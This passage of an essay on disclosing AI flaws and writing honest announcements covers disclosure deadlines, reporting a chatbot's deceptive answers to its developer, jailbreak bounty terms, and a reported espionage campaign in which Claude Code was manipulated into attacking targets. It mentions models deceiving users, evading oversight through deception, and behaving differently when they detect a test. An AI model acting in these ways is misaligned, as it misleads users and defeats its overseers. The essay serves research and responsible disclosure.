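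However, CTS Labs had sent its full report and working attack code to Trail of Bits, an American security firm, and paid it for a review. Dan Guido, the firm's head, said publicly that the flaws were real and the code worked, and he acknowledged the payment. A false claim would have hurt the firm's reputation, and AMD could soon have contradicted it. About a week later, AMD confirmed the flaws and promised updates.

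Trail of Bits and AMD both added that an attacker would first need administrator access to the computer, which already allows a lot of damage. The flaws were real, but CTS Labs had made them sound more urgent than they were for most users. A reviewer's confirmation that a result is real does not show that it matters as much as the announcement suggests.

Ilia Luk-Zilberman, the company's chief technology officer, defended the timing. He proposed that finders tell the public and the vendor about flaws and their impact on the same day, but withhold the details until there is a fix. Project Zero's notices resemble this proposal, except that they leave out the impact. That omission worries Schneier, but it also keeps Project Zero from damaging a vendor with a claim of severity that nobody else can check.

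### The dispute over the 90-day window

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argued that large language models had made the rule "clearly insufficient". Anthropic shortened its deadlines three days later. The table compares the two new policies with Project Zero's old rule, CERT/CC's default and OpenAI's June 2025 policy.

| Policy | Details published if there is no fix | Details published if there is a fix |
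|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 90 | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | Day 90, changing to day 60 on 2 February 2027 and day 30 on 3 January 2028 | The same day as without a fix |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Day 30 for serious flaws, day 45 for others | 30 days after the fix |
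| OpenAI, June 2025 | No default deadline | No default deadline |

A 90-day embargo while a flaw is being fixed protects users only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime. In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw that let people buy from an online shop without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he asked how many others had found it and said nothing. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that the company's programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

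These are signs of a real change, but neither measures how often attackers rediscover a flaw. Anand's example was a simple mistake in one shop. Google doesn't say how much the total number of reports grew, so the share of duplicates may have risen much less than fifteenfold. Rediscovery was also common before current AI tools. Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* cites a study of more than 4,300 flaws, in which others rediscovered 20% of the Android flaws within 90 days.

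Attackers can see from a patch which code the vendor changed, but working out the flaw used to take experts days or weeks. Anand used a language model to turn the patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. The attack could only knock a site offline, but Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. On this view, withholding details for an extra 30 days after a patch hides nothing from attackers and leaves defenders with less information. Anthropic still waits 30 days, so it evidently sees some value in a delay.

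Anand's third example is an embargo that failed. In May 2026 Hyunwoo Kim, who had found a flaw in the Linux kernel, agreed on five days of secrecy with the companies and projects that distribute Linux. Within hours, outsiders who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, and no distributor had a patch ready. This is strong evidence that secrets have become hard to keep, but it doesn't support any particular deadline, because a 30-day embargo would have failed too. Some groups had already settled on very short embargoes. Dahlman (2026) notes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the open-source mailing lists he was writing on accept embargoes of 14 days at most.

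Vendors that Project Zero consulted objected that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadlines would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), they also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones, or make some vendors stop trying. In response, the team phased in the shorter deadlines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

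The main constraint may be how quickly people can fix the flaws. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered so far in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, and quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic's response is to send a patch or workaround with each report where possible and to agree on a manageable rate of reports before sending a project a large batch.

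Stanley, whose work includes coordinating fixes for large open-source projects, weighs embargoes against immediate publication in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). So many reports arrive that his colleagues break embargoes by accident, and publishing reports immediately would let more people help. But other colleagues told him that AI services are slow and expensive to run, so one person's discovery doesn't mean that anybody could repeat it cheaply. For now he keeps embargoes and tells colleagues to use them only when necessary. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI leaves disclosure timelines open because its models may find more complex flaws, which could take longer to fix.

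Of the 46 flaws on Project Zero's list that were reported in 2026 and whose 90 days had run out by early November, vendors resolved 15 within 30 days and 21 within 60. Under a 30-day deadline, the team would have published the other 31 before a fix unless the vendors had worked faster. Some surely would have, since people tend to use the time they are given. Still, Project Zero used to defend publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that attackers needed skill and time to exploit them, and it now says that language models have reduced the need for both. The evidence makes a good case for ending the 30-day wait after a patch, but the case for a 30-day deadline for fixing a flaw depends on vendors speeding up, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

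### What a team with a detector can borrow

The most useful practice to copy is setting a release date that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Project Zero used to argue with vendors about whether a flaw counted as fixed. It still records whether they have fixed it, but the answer no longer affects the date. The invented team would face the same kind of argument if it promised to release its 400 answers "when the second test set is ready", because only the team can say when that is. The six-month limit in its plan avoids that argument.

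The team could also copy Project Zero's small first notice. It would announce that it has tested a detector of deceptive answers on 400 examples, and give the date when it will publish the examples, the labels and the design. Readers can accept a notice from Project Zero without evidence because everybody expects complex software to contain flaws. A detection rate of 95% is much harder to take on trust. A team that followed Project Zero strictly would withhold the 95% figure until it published the data. It would get less attention but still have a public record of when it did the work.

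The security timetable doesn't fit the embargo on the 400 answers, which no patch will ever end. Vendors need 90 days, or 30, to write a fix, and finders keep the period short because attackers may find the flaw too. But if another group independently builds an equally good detector, the public is better off. The length of this embargo should therefore depend on how long the team needs to prepare its material and how many people are relying on the detector's flags in the meantime.

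Enforcement is also weaker for the hypothetical team. In security, the finder sets the vendor's deadline and can publish if the vendor does nothing. The team sets its own deadline, holds the only copy of the evidence and may benefit from delay. It could give a copy to an outside body, such as a university library, with instructions to publish on the promised date.

The team has no vendor to confirm its result, but it can still show the evidence privately to people who doubt it, as Kaminsky did. Sharing the 400 answers this way is less risky than sharing his flaw was, because a leak would spoil a test set rather than put the internet at risk.

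The security timetable does fit prompts that expose an unfixed flaw in a commercial model, where the developer is the equivalent of the vendor. The plan's six-month limit for these prompts is about twice Project Zero's 90 days. The team could justify the longer limit if retraining a model takes longer than patching a program, much as Project Zero still allows extra time for some hardware flaws. Otherwise the team should start from 90 days and extend the period only if the developer gives a reason.

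## Reporting model failures to AI developers first

Suppose that 40 of the 100 deceptive answers in the invented team's test came from one company's chatbot, which the public is using now. While measuring its detector, the team has also found a flaw in someone else's product. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot's lies can therefore count as a flaw even if its developer never wrote a rule against lying. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. If some of the 40 answers misled real customers, the team may also have incidents to report, and more reason to report quickly.

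### When a test result creates a duty to warn

The team has a moral duty to warn the company if people rely on the model and the company can protect them better than they can protect themselves. Much of the material in a typical deception test doesn't meet these conditions. If researchers trained a model to lie for the test, its developer learns nothing new from its lies. If they instructed a deployed model to play a liar, it may only have followed the instruction. The case for a warning is strongest when a deployed model lies in response to the kind of question its users ask.

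The team should send the company all 40 answers, including any that the detector missed. If the team has also run the detector on other conversations with the chatbot, it should read the flagged ones before reporting them, because some will be false alarms.

The figure of 40 in 100 is the chatbot's share of the deceptive answers in a collection whose prompts the team chose. It doesn't mean that the chatbot lies 40% of the time. The company will need to know how many honest answers the chatbot gave to similar prompts, and even then nobody will know how often it lies in ordinary use.

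### What to put in the report and what to ask for

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that a model's name is not enough to act on. Developers also need the version, the mode (such as extended thinking), the finder's location (which affects which laws apply), and how the finder accessed the model (through the company's website, a programming interface or another firm's product). Most forms asked only for the name or left the rest to free text. Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked for this.

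The report should also include how often the failure occurs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when staff can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the failure happens once in a hundred tries. OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time in reports that an attacker's text can hijack an AI agent. The invented team could run each of its 40 prompts 20 times and report how many times each one produced the failure.

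The team would send the full transcripts, with dates and settings, and explain why it considers each answer deceptive rather than mistaken. Otherwise the company may reasonably treat the answers as ordinary errors. The team should also tell the company who could be harmed, whether the prompts work on other companies' models, and when it will publish. It should hold back some similar prompts to test any fix, since the company may train the chatbot on the 40 prompts it receives.

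In return, the team should ask for a reply from a person, an attempt to reproduce the failure, and either a date for a fix or a statement that none is coming. It should also ask the company to confirm in writing that it won't sue or close the team's accounts over the tests.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers often have to break a company's usage policy to find a failure. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from legal action if it followed the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To stop attackers from posing as researchers, companies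 could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The paper's account of researchers holding back for fear of reprisal comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals, one of which is safe harbours. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), another is a standard report template with rules of conduct, such as doing no harm to users and protecting privacy. The third and most ambitious is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would share reports across the industry and keep a public record of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Stanford HAI says that people who found flaws had previously either emailed the developer and heard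 nothing more or shamed it on social media, and neither approach ensured a fix.

Someone who reports a model failure still can't assume they are protected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that safe-harbour terms may not clearly cover reports that a company excludes from its security programme. The invented team has little to fear if it asked the chatbot only ordinary questions. If it had to break the usage policy, it should copy its transcripts out of the account before contacting the company.

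### Which developers accept reports on model behaviour

Barton-Cooper looks for weaknesses in AI models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their essay is about jailbreaks, which are ways to bypass a model's safeguards. They write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, mainly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. They say a researcher outside those programmes has no safe way to report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons.

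Anthropic provides ways to report some model failures. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a form for reporting jailbreaks that consistently draw out information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an email address for safety issues, jailbreaks and "similar concerns". If the chatbot were Anthropic's, the hypothetical team could send its 40 answers to that address.

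The team would have more trouble with other developers, because it has no jailbreak or security hole to report. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account controls. It excludes jailbreaks but may accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The flaw shown in the 40 answers might lead directly to user harm, but it may not have a discrete fix, since making a model more honest may require retraining it.

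Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, which would probably include deception. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google directs complaints about content to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark a response as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but they couldn't describe how they had obtained it or track their report. They add that Meta also excludes model behaviour from its disclosure programme.

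xAI, now SpaceXAI, keeps model safety out of its bounty too, but xAI gives a separate email address for it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company states in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it takes every report seriously. It may have acted on this one without telling him, and a single case doesn't establish how it treats reports in general. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether users are any safer, and so needs a publication date that doesn't depend on a reply.

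### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of harmful biology questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. They also need permission to disclose the test questions, the safeguards or information about the models. Anthropic may publish whatever participants submit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI's bounty for biological risks. Those terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

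Some of this secrecy protects the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy before a flaw is fixed, but they argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and warn governments and other affected developers sooner. This seems right, since a company can keep prompts and harmful outputs secret without hiding that a flaw existed. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a publication deadline for flaws the company finds in other people's software, but the company gives its bounty participants no date for publishing.

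Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it more open because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly intervened to have access to the model suspended over its cyber capabilities. Security researchers' long tradition of publishing flaws may also have contributed. Anthropic cites their view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

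Anthropic and its partners have also drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. All 40 deceptive answers would probably get that rating, because they harm the user rather than help an attacker. The invented team therefore can't use this scale and will have to explain in its own words what a user could lose by believing each answer.

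The team should not join a confidential bounty to report a flaw it has already found. Under terms like Anthropic's, the team would need permission to publish the 40 answers, and without those answers it could not release the full set of 400 it has promised.

### Why developers exclude these reports

In 2024 Google gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty. They usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. OpenAI told finders on Bugcrowd, the site that hosts its bounty, that safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that addressing them often takes substantial research, and directed them to a separate form.

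These reasons justify refusing to pay for reports more than refusing to accept them. Duplicates don't matter if no money is at stake, and a developer that needs to do research can use the reported examples. The argument about the user's own session fails when the model deceives the user, since that user is the one who needs protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes don't always take long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. But sorting the reports takes staff time. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the bounty's first year, and about one in six led to a fix or other mitigation.

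Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They cite a warning by legal scholars, and they note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability before withdrawing its support. This shows that developers worry about liability, but not that any of them ignored a report for that reason.

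A company can exclude a flaw from its bounty without barring the finder from disclosing it. Google asks for reasonable notice before disclosure and pays only finders who allow time for a fix, but it says "we buy bugs, not silence".

### When several developers have the same flaw

Models with similar designs or shared training data can have the same flaws. Before contacting the company, the hypothetical team should try its prompts on other widely used models and send a separate report to each developer whose model fails. Developers seldom do this for the finder. Longpre and colleagues surveyed reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic asks for separate reports in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws, but its bounty agreement appears to forbid them without permission.

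They built FLARE-AI, a free online form, to make reporting easier. The finder must answer six questions and can answer up to 30, and the tool then produces a report that other software can read and suggests who should get it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as sending reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* lists CERT/CC's parent institute among the possible recipients. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called the tool a demo when they released it on 1 July 2026 and said it delivered reports to only a few organisations. For now, a finder should also download the report and send it to each recipient directly.

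*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could let recipients subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report marked "Llama 3.3". The body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also grade each report, notify all affected developers at once under a limited embargo, and publish how long fixes take. Developers would pay for the rewards, so the body would need protection from their influence. Three members of the US House of Representatives have introduced a bill to make NIST, the government's standards institute, responsible for reporting standards and a central database, according to a news article reposted by traeai.

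O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a government clearing house for reports of AI models' dangerous abilities rather than their flaws. Developers and outside researchers would report evidence of these abilities to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", such as government agencies and AI companies, before the public heard of them. If an ability couldn't be patched, the defenders might instead strengthen what it threatens, such as critical infrastructure.

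O'Brien and colleagues take their definition of a dangerous ability from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. It includes evading human oversight through deception. The invented team's finding would qualify if the chatbot could hide its actions from the people supervising it, but probably not if it only claims to have finished tasks that it hasn't. Experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues found existing definitions too vague, which the paper warns could lead companies to flood the coordinator with reports or withhold important ones. O'Brien and colleagues also found that no agency was clearly responsible for the risk of AI deception, so a report about it might reach the government but not anyone prepared to act.

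### The invented team's notices and dates

The team uses a 90-day disclosure limit, as in software security, as the starting point for its schedule. It notifies the company two weeks before announcing the detector, because reporters may guess which chatbot supplied the 40 answers.

| Date | Day | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2027 | 0 | Sends the company the full report, the date of the detector announcement and the publication date of 3 May |
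| 9 February | 7 | If no person has replied, sends the report again by another route and contacts members of the company's safety staff |
| 16 February | 14 | Announces the detector without naming the chatbot or releasing the prompts; if there is still no reply, reports the flaw to CERT/CC and tells the company |
| 19 March | 45 | Asks whether the company has reproduced the failure and needs more time |
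| 19 April | 76 | Sends the company a draft of the public account and offers to print its response |
| 3 May | 90 | Names the chatbot and publishes what kind of lies it told, the counts from the repeated runs and the company's response |
| 16 August | 195 | Reaches the six-month limit for releasing the prompts |

CERT/CC may decline the case, since deceptive answers are not a conventional software flaw. If it accepts, its usual 45-day period before public disclosure would end on 2 April, a month before the team's own date. The team should warn the company of this.

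If the company never answers, the team still publishes on 3 May. It can release the prompts the same day if they are ordinary questions. If someone else could use them to make the chatbot lie to its users, for instance by hiding them in a web page, the team should keep to its release plan.

Any extension the company asks for should end by 16 August. If the company reports a fix early, the team can test it with the prompts it kept back and publish as soon as the chatbot passes. The team doesn't need to allow time for users to install the fix, because the company runs the chatbot on its own servers and can update it for everyone at once.

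## Writing an announcement that the evidence can support

The invented team will announce its detector on 16 February 2027 and plans to put part of its evidence online the same day. Most people will see only the announcement, or a news story that shortens it, so the announcement has to make the limits of the result as easy to find as the result itself.

The team should state the exact claim, the versions of the detector and of the models it tested, the kind and number of test answers, who labelled them, and how uncertain the figures are. It should also state what material it is withholding, why, and when it will release it, and who outside the team has checked the result. If nobody has, it should say so.

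An exact claim is one that could be shown to be false, such as "our detector flagged 95 of these 100 deceptive answers" rather than "our detector makes AI trustworthy". The versions of the chatbot and the detector matter because developers can change a chatbot without renaming it, and a new threshold changes how often the detector flags answers. Readers need to know who labelled the answers because the people who built the detector may unintentionally settle doubtful cases in its favour. They can reduce that risk by labelling every answer before they run the detector.

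### The Oxford proposal for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, want NeurIPS to make authors put much of this in writing. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers disclose more evidence for claims that matter more, but that the reverse is true of claims about the safety of the most powerful models. They call this an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a standard image-recognition result usually release the code, the model and a fixed test set, but developers who report that outside attackers found no dangerous ability in a model typically publish a few paragraphs and no test procedure.

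The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main evidence offered that the most important claims have the weakest support, but it can't show this because it scores developers rather than claims. Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100, and none adequately reported the overlap between training and test data.

The proposed rules would apply when a paper uses a result to argue that a powerful general-purpose model is ready for deployment, is below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They would exempt a bare benchmark score but cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, including strategic deception, "regardless of headline finding". It is therefore unclear whether they would cover the invented team's 95% figure alone. They would clearly apply if the team added that its detector makes chatbots safe to deploy.

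Authors would submit a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim in the paper with its scope, the material needed to evaluate it, the level of disclosure and any uncertainty that limited access creates. Writing one would help the hypothetical team even if no conference asked for it. The team has counts to support its detection rate and false alarm rate, but it would have no evidence to list for the claim "protects users from deceptive chatbots".

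The inventory includes a scope statement, in which the authors say which system they tested (for example, an intermediate version of the model or the public one), whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which other components were present, such as monitoring or human review. They also describe what remains uncertain, including whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Reviewers would treat a claim without this information as limited, however much data the authors released.

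Each claim then falls into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute for it, and model versions, so that others can rerun the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
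| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody can review the evidence | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers sort material by who may see it, whereas these tiers also limit what authors may conclude from it. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "right-scaling" for limiting a claim to what reviewable evidence can support.

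They illustrate the rule with an invented model. Its developer claims that the model gives too little help with weapons of mass destruction to cross a danger threshold, and lets a confidential panel examine the 2,400 test prompts. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample, the testers did not let the model act as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test. The developer also reports 90 days of use without an increase in incidents, but outsiders can't review that evidence, so it stays in the paper as background and can't help justify releasing the model.

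Five questions on the conference's checklist would put the system into practice. The table shows how the invented team could answer them on the day of its announcement.

| Question | The invented team's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the paper make a safety claim about a frontier model? | Yes, if the team argues that its detector makes a model safe enough to use; otherwise unclear |
| Which tier applies to each claim, and why? | Public for both rates, except for prompts that expose an unfixed flaw, which need controlled review |
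| Have the authors provided the prompts, judging instructions, scoring rules and version identifiers? | Only in part, because 360 of the 400 answers and their prompts are still secret |
| What is the scope of each claim? | An offline test on selected answers, not live conversations |
| Does every numerical claim include a measure of uncertainty? | Yes, if the team adds a range to each rate |

The team does badly on the third question. The proposal rates the evidence available at peer review and has no tier for material that authors promise to publish later. It also doesn't accept the need to keep a test set fresh as a reason for secrecy. The team can still use right-scaling to decide what it may say in February. Until outsiders can examine the answers, the 95% is the team's report of its own test, which isn't sufficient reason for anyone to rely on the detector.

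The plan would start with the checklist alone. In the second year, a confidential panel of five to seven people would review at most five papers. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label showing how far others could check them. NeurIPS could also reject a paper whose authors had asked for controlled review in bad faith. Vishwarupe and colleagues report no response from NeurIPS, and accepting a position paper would not commit the conference to its proposals.

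### Objections to the Oxford proposal

One of the five objections Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that some safety tests are too dangerous to publish. They reply that the controlled tier doesn't require publication, and that medical ethics boards and security coordinators already review sensitive material in private. This works where a suitable reviewer exists. NeurIPS has no secure facilities and would depend on government institutes and independent evaluators to provide them. The pilot has room for only five papers, so some authors might have to weaken a sound claim because nobody had time to review it.

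Developers may also not need NeurIPS, because they can publish safety claims on their own websites, where governments will read them. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that laboratories submit their most important technical work to the conference because peer review gives it legitimacy. Their own main example suggests otherwise, since Anthropic made its safety case for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, in a technical report and a risk assessment with key sections redacted. A conference rule would not have applied to either document. I think this is the most serious weakness of such a rule, because the claims that most affect the public are the most likely to escape it.

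A related worry is that strict rules would drive companies away from the conference. The reply is that companies already combine public reports with private briefings, and that an inability to meet even the controlled standard is "information about the claim". That may be so, but a company could also refuse review to protect a trade secret, and readers would then learn little from the refusal about whether the claim is true.

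Other critics say that repeating a test proves little if models behave differently in real use. The scope statement is meant to warn readers of this possible difference, but they would still not know how large it is.

The last objection is that confidential reviewers may leak material or favour the companies they review. To guard against this, the proposal includes fixed terms, access logs and a ban on panel members reviewing anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. These precautions are sensible, although Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified reviewers is small, and the ban would shrink it further.

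### What US law asks of a seller

The Oxford rules would apply to researchers who want to publish at a conference. Companies that advertise a detector in the United States are already covered by a long-standing FTC policy, which requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the advertiser says that "tests prove" something, it must already have tests that prove it. Evidence gathered afterwards doesn't undo the violation, although it may persuade the FTC not to bring a case.

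What counts as reasonable depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires scientific evidence for claims about a product's safety features, and a deception detector might count as one.

The Workado case shows how an advertiser can break this rule with a real test result. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or test the model behind its AI-text detector. Students in Norway had trained it for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and posted the model and its test results online. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text and advertised the tool for marketing copy, including text from other AI systems.

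According to the FTC's complaint, the model caught 53.2% of AI-written, non-academic text. The FTC's press release wrongly gave this detection rate, rounded to 53%, as the tool's accuracy. The model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%. The accuracy Workado advertised was far too high by either measure. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

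The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 21 August 2025, lists the records Workado must keep if it makes such claims again. These include the test data and its sources, the steps taken to keep training examples out of the test, and the reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. Any team with a detector could keep the same records. Having to explain why the test suited the product's use would have exposed Workado's mistake at once.

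The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said Workado would have to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, though one of its definitions still mentions it. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish how effective its tool was. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection.

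The FTC has since become more cautious about regulating AI, but not about policing false accuracy claims. DiResta (2026) notes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC cancelled an order in December 2025 against Rytr, whose writing tool people could use to produce fake reviews. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy under which a company may be deceiving customers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to be wrong.

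Many early claims fall outside the rule. The FTC Act covers companies organised for their own profit or that of their members, and Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group, notes that lawyers generally read this as excluding non-profits, with some exceptions. The Act, reprinted in *Appendix C. Federal Trade Commission Act*, also exempts banks and certain transport and communications companies. The rule would probably cover a start-up looking for customers but not a university group that gives its detector away.

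Scientific papers have some protection too. In 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed a drug maker's lawsuit over a journal article that compared its product with a rival's. According to the Bureau of National Affairs' *Study's Conclusions Are Protected Speech, Not False Ad Claims, Second Circuit Says* (2013), the court's view was that scientific conclusions about unsettled questions can't support a false advertising claim. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Second Circuit Holds Controverted Scientific Article Non-Actionable Opinion* reports the court's reasoning that such conclusions are tentative and open to revision. A false count of the answers a detector flagged would be harder to defend as an opinion. The case arose under the Lanham Act, which lets businesses sue each other, so it doesn't settle what the FTC can do.

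### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

A company can have evidence for a claim and still leave outsiders unable to judge it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributed with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to heise online's summary of the report, *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the group manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 targets, and the tool carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion work by itself.

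Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report on the cyberattack contained no indicators of compromise. Other organisations use these traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, to search their own systems for the same attacker. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the attackers and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. The attackers had compromised only a handful of the 30 targets.

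Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But in remarks quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she said it was unclear which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the model's output was. Readers can't interpret "80% to 90%" without those details, because the figure depends on what Anthropic counted, and a thousand routine scans may matter less than one human decision about which company to attack.

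BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. But Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, replied to some of the criticism in an interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others under private agreements, but had chosen not to release them publicly. He based the attribution partly on the choice of targets and on similarities with earlier Chinese operations. The attackers also worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not reveal all the evidence.

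Klein also said that people had built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's results before it moved on to the next stage. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said the operation was "not fully automatic". Anthropic hadn't hidden the human role, since its own diagram showed at least four points where a person checked Claude's output, but it had given more prominence to Claude's autonomy.

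None of this shows that the report was wrong. Private sharing may have helped the companies that needed the indicators most, and publishing them could have revealed to the attackers what Anthropic had found. But the public can't count private sharing as confirmation until a recipient says what it checked and what it found. Anthropic could have defined its percentage and reported how often people intervened, without naming any victims.

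### Two versions of the invented announcement

The invented team could make similar mistakes in a few lines:

> We have solved AI lie detection. Our detector is 95% accurate, with almost no false alarms, and it works on today's leading chatbots. Independent experts have confirmed our results. Companies can finally deploy AI that people can trust. For safety reasons we cannot share the technical details yet, but we will do so soon.

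The evidence supports this version:

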